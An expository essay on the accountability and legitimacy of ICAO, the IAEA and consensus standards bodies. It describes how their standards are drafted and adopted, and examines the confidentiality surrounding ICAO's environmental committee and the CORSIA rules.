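# Accountability and Democratic Legitimacy of Expert-Run Intergovernmental Standard-Setters

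## What these bodies are and how they are judged

An intergovernmental expert body is an organisation that states create so that specialists can draft technical rules and state representatives can adopt them. Such rules govern how aircraft stay apart in the air and how nuclear power stations guard against accidents. The people who live with the rules did not elect the drafters, and most do not know who they are. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Their debate concerns accountability (whether the rule-makers have to answer to anyone) and legitimacy (whether they have the right to make the rules).

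### The organisations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states. It was established by the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944. The member states meet as an Assembly at least once every three years and elect a smaller governing Council. The Council adopts ICAO's Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs, and publishes them as annexes to the Chicago Convention. ICAO counts more than 12,000 SARPs in 19 annexes. Flying's *Do You Know ICAO?* lists subjects ranging from aerodromes to units of measurement. A standard is a specification that ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight, while a recommended practice is one it considers only desirable. States undertake to conform to standards, but a state that does otherwise can notify ICAO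 of the difference. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and it describes interpreting and implementing its standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works under its own treaty, the IAEA Statute, and each member state has one vote in its General Conference. The Statute empowers the agency to set safety standards for the "protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". Tonhauser, then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, described the system in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009). The standards cover nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste and general matters such as emergency preparedness. They form a hierarchy of Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements and Safety Guides. Membership alone does not bind a state to them, but they bind the IAEA in its own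 operations, and a state that wants the agency's technical help must sign an agreement to apply them to whatever the agency assists.

A non-binding standard can still become law through other bodies' rules. For instance, ICAO's requirements and European agreements on road and rail freight draw on the IAEA's transport regulations for radioactive material. Tonhauser also argues that governments sometimes take up non-binding texts more readily than treaties. The IAEA adopted a code of conduct on radioactive sources in 2003, and by 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to it. Only 10 states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety over the same years. This comparison slightly overstates the code's advantage, because the convention dates from 1994 and many of the states with the most reason to join had done so before 2003.

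Private organisations do similar work without a treaty basis. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, usually written CEN-CENELEC. All of these are consensus standards organisations. Committees of interested parties write the standards, and the organisations adopt them by consensus and national votes. A company may ignore such a standard unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. EU law often comes close to requiring it. When CEN-CENELEC writes a standard at the European Commission's request and the EU's Official Journal cites it, a firm that follows this "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. A joint committee, JTC 21, is writing such standards for the EU's AI Act.

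### What the experts decide

A body is technocratic to the extent that people gain a say in it through expertise rather than by winning an election or representing an interest. The IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the agency's standards work, is a fairly pure case. In Tonhauser's account, it had 28 members chosen for their technical competence, and lawyers took no part in the process. The specialised committees below it began the same way. The agency later invited every member state to nominate members to promote broader adherence to the standards, presumably because too few governments had been persuaded by the experts' competence alone. ICAO is more mixed because specialists do much of the drafting, but the Council that adopts the result consists of states.

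Safety standards involve value judgements as well as facts, which weakens the case for leaving them to specialists. Suppose engineers find that letting aircraft fly closer together over an ocean would raise the expected rate of collisions from one in 400 years to one in 200, and would also save fuel and make room for more flights. The engineers are the right people to produce those numbers, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the saving is worth the added risk, or whether passengers should bear that risk in exchange for lower fares.

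The same choice is implicit in the official vocabulary. Deciding that a specification is "necessary" for safety presupposes that some level of safety is enough. The only way to eliminate the danger from a reactor is not to build it, so "minimization of danger" requires someone to decide how much to spend on each further reduction in risk. ICAO's stated aim is air transport for all by 2050 with zero fatalities and net zero carbon emissions. More flying makes the other two targets harder to reach, and no measurement determines how much of one goal to give up for another.

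### Global administrative law

Unelected officials within countries also write detailed rules that contain hidden choices of this kind. The usual remedy is administrative law, which may require an agency to announce a draft, consult the people it affects, give reasons and face review, often by a court. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, proposed viewing international rule-makers in the same way. They argued that much of what such bodies do is administration, rather than treaty-making or settling disputes between states, and needs the same kinds of controls.

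Kingsbury and colleagues define global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles, practices and supporting social understandings that affect the accountability of global administrative bodies. The definition includes five requirements. A body must let outsiders see what it is deciding (transparency), hear their views (participation), explain its choice (reasoned decision), and keep to its powers and its own procedures (legality). Somebody must also be able to examine the rule afterwards and provide a remedy (review). A body can meet a requirement weakly. For example, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which Kingsbury and colleagues cite, hears complaints from people affected by a Bank project, but it can only report and recommend, and cannot stop the project.

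The proposal challenged a traditional defence of international organisations, which holds that there is no accountability gap because the organisations answer to states, and governments answer to their own voters and courts. ICAO's remark about sovereign responsibility belongs to this tradition. Kingsbury and colleagues reply that global rules now settle so much of domestic regulation that the formal step of national implementation no longer gives a country real independence, and that some global bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. They concede that how far this has gone is a matter of judgement. Their reply is clearly strong for aviation, because an airline that flies to 50 countries needs all 50 to accept its aircraft and crews, and a government that departs from the common standard makes trouble for its own carriers. It is weaker where a state can ignore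 a standard without serious consequences.

Kingsbury and colleagues sort global administration into five ideal types that overlap in practice. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in Global Regulatory Governance*, Kingsbury and Stewart list the IAEA among the formal intergovernmental organisations and ISO among the private bodies. ICAO belongs in the same category as the IAEA because it has a treaty, a secretariat and a governing council.

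| Type | How it works | An example from Kingsbury and colleagues | Place of the standard-setters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | States set it up by treaty or executive agreement | The World Health Organization, which assesses health risks and issues warnings | ICAO and the IAEA |
| Network of national regulators | Officials cooperate informally, with no binding procedure for decisions | The Basel Committee of central bankers | None of them, though their experts often come from national regulators |
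| Distributed administration | National agencies carry out an international regime | Environmental regulators that implement climate agreements | National aviation and nuclear authorities that apply ICAO or IAEA standards |
| Hybrid body | Governments and private actors decide together | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | CEN-CENELEC in part, when it works at the European Commission's request |
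| Private body | A non-governmental organisation makes the rules | ISO | ISO, the IEC and CEN-CENELEC |

ICAO adopts an aviation rule and a national authority then enforces it, so each may tell a passenger with a complaint that the other is responsible.

### Who answers to whom

Everyone in this debate wants to claim the word "accountable", so it needs a strict definition. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as an arrangement in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. An accountable body must therefore explain its conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it. Any claim that a body is accountable should specify who answers to whom, for what, and with what sanction.

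Accountability is fairly clear for the ICAO Council. Its member states answer to the Assembly for how they govern the organisation, and the sanction is losing their seats at the next general election, in 2028 (Thome, 2026, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*). This sanction is blunt, because a government might lose its seat for reasons unrelated to any standard, or keep it despite a bad one.

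Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A check, such as a presidential veto, prevents an action from being taken without someone else's cooperation. Accountability mechanisms, such as impeachment, apply after the action, although the prospect of punishment can deter abuse in advance. By this definition, a state that objects to a draft standard before it takes effect is exercising a check. A body might be subject to many such checks and still face no consequences when a standard turns out badly.

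Grant and Keohane's analysis is most useful on the second question, to whom power-wielders are accountable. In the delegation model they answer to those who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model they answer to those their decisions affect. A national election satisfies both models, because voters entrust the government with power and also live under its laws. Above the state, the two groups differ. In Grant and Keohane's example, the World Bank could answer to the US Treasury Secretary, whose government helped to create and fund it, or to the poor people its projects are supposed to help. Officials who mean accountability to the Treasury and campaigners who mean accountability to the poor can both use the word correctly and still be talking about different things.

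ICAO and the IAEA do quite well by the test of delegation, because states created them, pay for them and elect their governing bodies. Grant and Keohane argue that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states are, which seems odd only if accountability is equated with participation. They do badly by the test of participation, but it is hard to know what doing well would involve. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at the oil cartel OPEC. Aviation standards affect passengers, crews, people who live under flight paths and, through the warming climate, everyone else, and no global public exists that could elect or dismiss a standard-setter on behalf of them all.

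Power can be delegated to an agent or to a trustee, and experts fit the trustee role better. An agent, like an employee, should do what the principal wants, and any departure is a failure. A trustee has discretion. Judges are the standard example, since their duty sometimes requires them to defy the people who appointed them. A nuclear engineer on an IAEA committee who backs a costly requirement against her own government's wishes has failed as an agent, but she may have done exactly what a trustee should. Much of the disagreement over expert bodies is about which role the experts hold. Trustees are harder to hold to account because they can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within their authority and served the purpose of their office, and often only other specialists can tell whether it did.

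Consensus standards organisations raise a different difficulty, which concerns the source of their authority. Grant and Keohane observe that only international organisations, not firms or non-governmental organisations, were explicitly authorised to act internationally. No group of states gave ISO its powers, so its authority is delegated by its members, the national standards bodies. The EU's arrangement with CEN-CENELEC is a partial exception, because a public authority requests the standard.

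### Whether they have the right

A body can be accountable to somebody and still have no right to make rules. Normative legitimacy means having that right, and perceived legitimacy means people believe the body has it. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, makes the same distinction between theories of what a political system must do to deserve acceptance and research that uses polls and votes to measure how much acceptance it has. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A popular regulator may be acting outside its powers, and a scrupulous one may be unpopular or, as is probably usual for bodies like ICAO, unknown.

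The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of normative legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the people who take part, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the common good. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she matches input, output and throughput legitimacy to government by, for and with the people, respectively.

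An example of input legitimacy in aviation is the extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly in November 2026, which filled four new seats on the Council, bringing it to 40 members. Ethiopia and Türkiye won 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported. These elections give governments real representation, but not all on the same terms. SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* lists three categories of seats: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states that ensure every major region is represented. Passengers can influence the Council only indirectly, by electing governments that send delegates, and those in countries without free elections lack even that influence.

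ICAO's procedure for writing a standard illustrates throughput. ICAO says the procedure typically takes about two years. It also calls the procedure "structured, transparent and multi-staged", which outsiders can test by trying to follow a draft from proposal to adoption.

Output legitimacy in aviation depends mainly on whether people survive their flights. ICAO's goal of zero fatalities is a clearer measure of success than most governments accept. Credit is harder to assign, because manufacturers, airlines, national regulators and accident investigators also work to prevent deaths.

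Schmidt treats the three as unequal. Good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation can make up for a policy that works poorly. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can damage both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured its achievements and strengthened the case of those who already called the EU undemocratic. If this holds outside the EU, it limits what global administrative law can achieve, since its five demands mostly concern procedure. An expert body with little participation could meet all five and still depend on its results for legitimacy.

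Domestic institutions can also have thin democratic input. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, recall Scharpf's point that every advanced democracy hands some decisions to people whom voters cannot directly dismiss, such as constitutional judges, central bankers, prosecutors and technical administrators. On this view, a safety standard written by specialists is no more suspect than an interest rate set by a central bank. The comparison is good but limited, because a national parliament can usually rewrite the mandate of an agency it created, while no single parliament can rewrite ICAO's. In October 2016, member states signed an amendment adding four seats to ICAO's Council, but it needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO did not receive the last of them until June 2026.

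## How ICAO and the IAEA write a standard

Specialists usually spend about two years on an ICAO standard before the enlarged Council votes on it. An IAEA standard takes longer, and most of the agency's standards are never put to a vote of states. Governments can influence either process at several points, but citizens can do so at very few, and usually only through somebody else.

### Proposing and drafting an ICAO standard

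Any member state, ICAO body or international organisation can propose a new SARP. Fidalgo de Freitas, in *From participation towards compliance*, reconstructed the procedure from ICAO's internal rules as they stood in 2007, because the Chicago Convention covers very little of it. He found no restrictions on what these bodies may propose. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), whose roughly 250 member airlines then accounted for 94% of scheduled international traffic, could propose a rule on search and rescue as freely as one on operating aircraft. Individual passengers had no right to propose SARPs.

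A proposal can join ICAO's work programme only if its subject is mature enough for a rule and other means cannot solve the problem. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, can then suggest a meeting to draft the text. It sends a working paper to states and selected organisations, which have three months to comment on the need for the meeting and on its agenda. The Council decides whether to hold the meeting.

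Every member state can attend such a meeting and vote. The Council can invite organisations to attend as observers, without a vote. Observers receive all the papers, take part in the debates and can propose amendments, but the meeting discusses an observer's amendment only if two states second it. The meeting's report must record minority views as well as the extent of agreement.

Smaller expert panels now do much of the drafting. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation, notes that most drafts reaching the Commission for a first review come from panels. States and international organisations propose the members, normally 12 to 15 per panel, and the Commission nominates them. All members can vote, so an airline industry specialist proposed by IATA can vote on a draft rule that airlines will have to follow, even though IATA has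 no vote at the larger meetings or in the Council.

The justification for this is that panel members serve as experts in a personal capacity, so Fidalgo de Freitas calls their connection to IATA "rather tenuous". But the pilots' federation, IFALPA (2016), described it in its magazine as essential to "consistently send the same pilot representative" to panel meetings. An organisation that picks a delegate and calls that person its representative presumably expects that person to argue its case. This may well improve the draft, since pilots know things that ministries do not, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a panel of independent experts.

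### The Air Navigation Commission

The panel's draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which has considered and recommended the SARPs in 17 of ICAO's 19 annexes. Governments nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them for three years. The commissioners are meant to be trustees. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, they act independently in the interest of civil aviation as a whole and do not represent any state or region.

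Governments still care about the seats. When the Commission's enlargement from 19 to 21 members became law in June 2026, the Council's president welcomed the "broader representation of States and their priorities" on both the Council and the Commission, according to ICAO. If commissioners set their nationality aside, adding more of them would not represent any state's priorities.

ICAO still listed 19 commissioners in October 2026, and the states that nominated them differed noticeably from those on the Council. European governments had nominated seven, including two nominated jointly by groups of smaller countries. African governments had nominated two, from Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda, although African states hold nine of the 40 Council seats. Russia had a commissioner but no Council seat, while India was on the Council but had no commissioner. A state can therefore have much more or less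 say in the technical work than in the final vote.

The Commission reviews each draft twice. In the preliminary review, it mainly decides whether the draft is ready for consultation. If it is, ICAO sends the draft to all member states and selected international organisations, which have three and a half months to reply. ICAO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, collect the replies in a working paper, add their own comments and propose what to do. In the final review, the Commission settles the text that goes to the Council. Observers from states and industry participate in the Commission's work but have little influence at this stage. IFALPA called the final review its last chance for input, and a "very limited" one, because major changes are difficult by then. An organisation that wants a different rule therefore has to make its case earlier, in the panel.

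Fidalgo de Freitas argues that the consultation obliges ICAO to give reasons, because ICAO has to analyse the comments it receives, and he concludes that ICAO takes those comments seriously. This would satisfy one of the demands of global administrative law. But he bases his conclusion on the written rules, and he acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much the panels' work influenced final decisions. A better test would compare drafts before and after consultation and count the changes.

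### The Council's vote

Adopting a standard requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council. When the Council had 36 members, this meant 24 votes, or about 12% of ICAO's 193 member states. The Council has had 40 members since the election of November 2026, so a standard now needs 27 votes, three more than before, or 14% of member states. In ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (2016), the Assembly gave "better balance" as the reason for enlarging the Council.

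Opponents can block a standard much more easily in the Council than after the Council adopts it. In the Council, 14 members can stop a draft by withholding their support. After adoption, only a majority of all member states can block the standard, so 97 governments must register their disapproval in time, and a government that does nothing helps the standard through. If the 27 states that voted for the standard stand by it, 58% of the remaining 166 must object. The enlargement left the 97-state threshold unchanged because it depends on the number of member states, not the size of the Council.

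The 14% figure makes the process sound less representative than it is, because it counts governments rather than people or flights, and China, India and the United States all sit on the Council. Belize and Equatorial Guinea do too, and each member has one vote, so the 27 votes could come from governments with most of the world's population or a rather small part of it. The other 153 member states, including Kenya and New Zealand, help to elect the Council and can comment on drafts, but they do not vote on adoption. A parliament also leaves detailed work to committees, but the whole chamber normally votes on the result, whereas ICAO's Assembly does not vote on SARPs.

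The vote is also an imperfect guide to who has influence. Fidalgo de Freitas quotes an air law textbook according to which a proposal with IATA's support has "a fair chance" of adoption, while IATA's opposition greatly reduces its prospects. Airlines have to carry out many of the rules, so the Council would risk adopting standards that fail in practice if it ignored airlines, but IATA still has a great deal of influence for an organisation with no vote.

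ICAO says the typical two years can vary with a proposal's urgency and subject. Fidalgo de Freitas counted about three years just from the first plan for a large drafting meeting to its opening. The figures probably apply to different routes, since a panel is much easier to convene than a conference of all member states.

### Planning and drafting an IAEA standard

IAEA staff formally start the process of writing a standard. The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work into 14 steps. A manager first assigns a technical officer, who studies gaps in the existing standards or feedback from their users. The officer then writes a plan, called a document preparation profile, explaining why the standard is needed, what it will cover and where it fits among the others. The plan must pass an internal committee of IAEA managers, one or more specialist review committees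 and the Commission on Safety Standards. These steps take at least seven months and come before any drafting of the standard itself.

The technical officer then prepares the draft with the help of outside experts. The officer proposes the experts, some of them suggested by review committee members, and IAEA directors approve them. Other international organisations, including ICAO and the World Health Organization, can co-sponsor a standard, and the officer should invite any co-sponsors to the drafting meetings. An ICAO panel votes on its own draft, whereas the IAEA's outside experts assist a member of staff who remains responsible for the text.

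A second staff member, the standards specialist, checks the draft for accuracy, consistency and clarity. The specialist's duties also include rewording or deleting statements that might have bad political or financial consequences for the IAEA. This allows an official to soften a safety document for reasons unrelated to safety, though it is understandable for an agency that depends on governments.

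### The IAEA's review committees

Five committees review the drafts, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport, and emergency preparedness and response. According to Tonhauser, the transport committee had more than 120 members in 2009 and the others had about 35 each. The committees work in English and decide by consensus.

The committees' current terms of reference, which the IAEA issued for 2024 to 2026, call on members to consult at home and present "a national view". ICAO's commissioners, by contrast, are supposed to set aside their governments' views. The IAEA's rule gives citizens a clearer line of responsibility, because a German member's position in a committee is supposed to be Germany's. It also leaves an expert less room to act as a trustee.

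Outside organisations can attend as observers if the agency agrees. The nuclear transport industry's association, for instance, reports in WNTI (2025) that it took part in the transport and emergency committees. When an observer's written comment on a draft conflicts with a member state's, the technical officer must give precedence to the state's.

A committee reviews each draft twice. At the first review, its members decide whether the draft is ready to go to all member states, which then have 120 days to comment. The technical officer collects the comments, revises the draft and prepares a table showing how each comment was handled. At the second review, the committee uses this table to check that the officer has treated the comments properly. Members are not expected to raise new points at this stage, so the process, like ICAO's, is least open when the text is nearly final.

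The draft then goes to the Commission on Safety Standards, which decides whether to endorse the committees' approval. By 2025 the Commission had 25 members, down from 28 in 2009, and all of them came from national nuclear regulators, as the Spanish regulator CSN (2025) reported. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* defines it as a body of senior government officials with national responsibility for nuclear safety rules, so it is less purely technocratic than a group of experts chosen only for their knowledge. Its members know which requirements their own agencies could enforce. They also help write the standards that international review missions use to assess those agencies.

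A proposed standard can fail at nine of the 14 steps. At three of those nine, the committee that can stop it is made up of IAEA managers and includes no representatives of member states.

### Which standards need the approval of states

In the final step, the Board of Governors, in which member states are represented, approves Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements. The Director General, who heads the agency's staff, can issue Safety Guides without a Board vote. The Fundamentals state principles, the Requirements say what "shall" be done to protect people, and the Guides say what "should" be done to meet the Requirements. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that users can take equivalent measures instead of those in a Guide.

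In 2019 the IAEA counted about 130 safety standards, of which one was the Fundamentals and 14 were Requirements. The remaining 115 or so were Guides, so nearly nine in ten standards did not need the Board's approval. The Board does vote on the most important documents, and in November 2025 it approved a revision of the transport requirements, as WNTI reported. But much of the practical detail is in the Guides, and a regulator that adopts a Guide's recommendations as national rules is using a text that no assembly of states has approved.

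This arrangement is harder to defend when the technical details left to Guides involve choices about cost and risk. For example, a Requirement might mandate protection against earthquakes, while a Guide recommends how rare an earthquake designers should plan for. That choice largely determines how much the protection costs and how much danger remains.

### Why an IAEA standard can take five years

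The 2020 manual gives a minimum time for every step. For a standard that needs the Board's approval, the minimums add up to between 31.5 and 43.5 months. The lower figure includes only two months for drafting, which is realistic for a short addendum but not for a whole new standard. A Guide takes 3.5 months less because it doesn't need the Board's approval.

| Stage | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Planning document and its reviews | 7 months |
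| Drafting | 2 to 12 months |
| First internal and committee reviews | 4 months |
| Comments by member states | 5 to 7 months |
| Revision and second reviews | 5 months |
| Editing and the Commission's endorsement | 4 months |
| Board of Governors, where required | 3.5 months |
| Publication | 1 month |

Even if drafting takes a year, the other stages take more than two-thirds of the total. The Commission meets only twice a year, so a draft that misses one meeting may wait six months for the next. A committee that rejects a draft can also send it back through earlier steps. IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, an account of a Commission meeting in 2014, puts the time from proposal to the Commission's endorsement at up to five years and attributes this to the need for quality, consistency and consensus.

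The agency has begun to treat the delay as a problem. In a long-term plan that the Commission approved in May 2025, the IAEA (2025) called for a review of the whole process, including the time each step takes. It proposed basing the length of the process on how new, complex and important for safety the subject is, so a small correction would no longer need as long a process as rules for a new kind of reactor.

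The two organisations differ most in who starts the work and who has the final vote:

| | ICAO standard | IAEA safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | A member state, an ICAO body or an international organisation | IAEA staff, drawing on gaps in existing standards or users' feedback |
| Drafters | An expert panel, or a meeting open to all member states | A technical officer with invited experts |
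| Reviewers | The Air Navigation Commission, member states and selected organisations | IAEA managers, the review committees, member states and the Commission on Safety Standards |
| Voters | Two-thirds of the Council, now 27 of 40 states | The Board of Governors for Fundamentals and Requirements; no vote of states for Guides |
| Typical duration | About two years to adoption | Three to five years to publication |

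### Where a citizen's comment can enter

Both organisations invite comments from governments and international organisations, but neither procedure gives individuals the right to comment directly. The IAEA does expect each government to consult interested parties at home and send in a summary of their views. It also posts the draft on its website during the comment period.

In Germany, the environment ministry announces each draft in the Federal Gazette, the government's official bulletin. Anyone with an interest can propose amendments to the ministry, which compiles them and forwards them to the IAEA. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, handles the administration for the ministry and describes the arrangement in *Development of IAEA safety standards*. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the drafts on its website, collects comments and sends feedback to the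 IAEA through the British committee members.

In a 2025 call for comments, ONR, the British regulator, asked whether a draft's objectives and scope were appropriate and whether its content represented "the current consensus among specialists in the field". Only a specialist can answer the question about consensus. Somebody who lives near a reactor could object to the objectives, but ONR did not ask how much risk local people should accept or how much money the operator should spend to reduce it. This kind of consultation works well for finding technical mistakes but is much less useful for settling disagreements over values.

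The process also filters public comments. ONR's deadline for comments on a draft guide to licensing nuclear installations was 25 April 2025, and the Commission had a guide on that subject before it in 2026, according to CSN (2026). A comment sent to ONR would have passed through the regulator and then the IAEA's technical officer, whose table of responses is organised around states' comments. The IAEA has no reason to respond to a citizen's point if the government leaves it out of its summary.

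There may be less time to use this route. Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, reported that the Commission supported cutting the comment period from 120 days to 60 and reviewing documents in one stage instead of two. The shorter comment period would save about two months in a process that takes three to five years, but it would give the German ministry half as long to announce a draft, collect proposals and send them on. Removing duplicate reviews by officials seems a better way to save time, because people outside the process would still have as long to respond.

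ICAO also relies on governments to pass on citizens' concerns. A national aviation authority could consult the public during the three and a half months it has to comment on a draft, but the procedure Fidalgo de Freitas describes does not require it to. Citizens can otherwise work through an organisation that can attend the Air Navigation Commission's meetings. The standing observers he named in 2007 represented airlines, airline pilots and air sports.

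## Who may attend and what the public may read

Citizens who want to influence an ICAO standard through an organisation need one that can attend ICAO's meetings and is free to report back to them. Hardly any organisation can do both for environmental standards, because ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) drafts them in closed meetings, and its members and observers must agree to keep its papers confidential. Most of what outsiders know about CAEP's secrecy comes from disputes over climate policy. ICAO's safety panels attract less attention from campaigners and journalists, so it is hard to tell how typical CAEP is.

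### How ICAO wrote the rules for CORSIA

In October 2016 ICAO's Assembly created the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) to compensate for growth in the emissions of international flights above their 2020 level. Airlines do this by buying carbon credits from projects that claim to reduce emissions elsewhere. *Visibility Unlimited* (2017), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimated demand for credits at 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2021 and 2035. As of September 2025 the scheme had not yet required any airline to use a credit, according to the Irish Examiner's *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body*.

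Whether CORSIA helps the climate depends on its detailed rules. Suppose a power station burns crop waste in place of some of its coal and sells the resulting credits to an airline. If the country also counts the emissions reduction towards its own Paris Agreement target, it and the airline have both claimed the same reduction. The rules must prevent this and exclude projects that exaggerate their reductions. Writing such rules requires specialists, but somebody also has to decide how much doubt about a credit is acceptable, and stricter rules make credits more expensive.

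The Council gave the drafting to CAEP, which in 2017 had 17 observers and members from 24 states. CAEP set up a task force with sub-groups on monitoring emissions, judging the quality of credits and keeping registries. Outsiders could see much less of this work than of the Assembly's original decision.

| Stage | Who took part | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the scheme | The Assembly | An open meeting, with many papers online |
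| Drafting the rules | The task force and its sub-groups | Nothing, unless they signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Reviewing the draft | CAEP's members and observers | A summary report, on sale after the meeting |
| Commenting on the draft | All member states | Neither the draft nor the comments |
| Adopting the rules | The Council | Meetings that were open in principle, but no working papers |

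ICAO sends draft standards to all its member states for comment, so Carbon Market Watch's 2017 briefing went too far in warning that most governments would have to implement rules they had not been able to analyse. Their citizens, however, could not analyse the rules beforehand. The International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, which includes Carbon Market Watch, complained in a later note, *Public participation and access to information at the International Civil Aviation Organisation*, that ICAO published neither the draft nor the states' replies. The public had to buy the reports of CAEP's meetings, for between $164 and $853, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU countries under scrutiny for their role in opaque aviation agency* (2019). That price might matter to a residents' group worried about noise, though hardly to an airline.

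ICAO's general rules for the Council's standing committees require more openness than this. Their meetings "shall be open to the public", and the guidance lists six subjects that justify closing a meeting, including aviation security, staff salaries and disputes between states. Environmental policy is not on the list. Carbon Market Watch concludes that ICAO is mostly breaking its own rules, but this isn't certain, because committees can set their own working methods and CAEP works under directives that the Council approved. In 2017 those directives were not public, so outsiders could not check whether CAEP was following them, which is a failure of legality as global administrative law understands it.

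### Who gets into the meetings

CAEP's observers attend by invitation and can speak but not vote. The International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation is the only observer that represents environmental groups. In 2017 its six members, including the World Wildlife Fund and the Environmental Defense Fund, shared one seat and had to agree on a single position. Carbon Market Watch counted seven industry observers, while Climate Home News' 2019 investigation, *Aviation's black box*, counted six in participants' lists from 2010 to 2019. Gabriel Labbate, the observer for the UN's environment programme, told Climate Home News that ICAO took a year to admit the programme, after two requests from its executive director.

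In January 2016 ICAO refused observer access to a delegation of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), saying that CAEP was a technical committee, not a political one. This distinction is hard to maintain. The EU already had an emissions trading system with a stricter climate target for airlines than CORSIA's, and its legislators later had to decide how to fit the two together, so they had good reason to want to know how the international rules were developing.

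If CAEP really is purely technical, somebody else must make the political choices, and the public should be able to watch them do it. ICAO's member states made one such choice about biofuels. CAEP had agreed on 12 sustainability criteria for the fuels that airlines could use under CORSIA, and the member states then dropped ten of them, according to Transport & Environment's *Airbus’ hold on EU aviation policy exposed*. (Transport & Environment is a campaign group and belongs to the coalition that observes CAEP.)

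The Council, which makes the final decision on standards, was not much easier to watch. Accounts of its meetings conflict. The International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, an environmental coalition, wrote in *Increased Transparency in ICAO Decision Making* (2016) that it could observe Council sessions but not speak or read the papers. An industry source told Climate Home News that large trade groups usually got in while environmental groups did not, and visitors needed a Council member to sign them into the building. ICAO replied that the public could attend open sessions when there were seats. When Climate Home News asked who had attended the latest meeting, ICAO declined to say because the meeting had been closed. It seems likely that the Council was formally open but that access in practice depended on having a delegation willing to help.

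### The confidentiality agreement

CAEP keeps its drafts, working papers and comments on a secure website, which members and observers can use only after signing an agreement. Under the terms that Climate Home News saw, observers had to compensate ICAO "without limitation" for any claims or losses arising from a disclosure. In theory, if an airline sued ICAO over a leaked document, the person who leaked it could have to pay all of ICAO's losses. Observers also had to tell ICAO promptly if a journalist or campaigner asked them for information, and to give details of the request. Lawyers at Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, considered the agreement a deterrent, though they did not think it legally unusual.

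The liability clause affected small organisations most. According to the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, it applied even when a disclosure was accidental or required by law, and charities' representatives had no authority to accept that risk for their employers. Confusion over the terms caused many of the coalition's members to lose access to the website and disrupted their participation in one CORSIA task force meeting.

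An observer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can still improve a draft by arguing with the other experts. But she can't warn the public about a bad draft while there is time to change it, and the people she speaks for can't judge how well she represents them. Admitting an environmental group to CAEP therefore does much less for public participation than it would if the group could report back.

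The agreement also makes governments harder to hold to account for ICAO's rules, because voters cannot judge their government's part in those rules without knowing what it argued for. In June 2018 a Dutch MEP asked the European Commission for seven papers that presented "European views" to CAEP on subjects such as aircraft emissions and supersonic noise. The Commission refused after consulting ICAO, which warned that disclosure would damage trust and force it to re-examine its communications with the EU. The Commission also noted that breaching confidentiality could lead to suspension from CAEP.

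The MEP complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her September 2019 ruling, *Besluit in zaak 236/2019/TE*, she held that documents about ICAO standards should generally be as accessible as documents about EU legislation, since the standards often end up in EU law. But she accepted the refusal to release the seven papers, which the Commission had written jointly with EU governments and several countries outside the EU. She was not convinced that the EU governments' objections justified secrecy, but overriding the other countries could harm relations with them and weaken Europe's position at ICAO.

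A European government can therefore put its position beyond its own citizens' reach by writing it together with a foreign government that wants it kept secret. Governments do have some choice about what they disclose. The United States and the environmental coalition both published versions of their CAEP papers, and the coalition kept its seat. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority put its *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* online.

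### Counting the delegates

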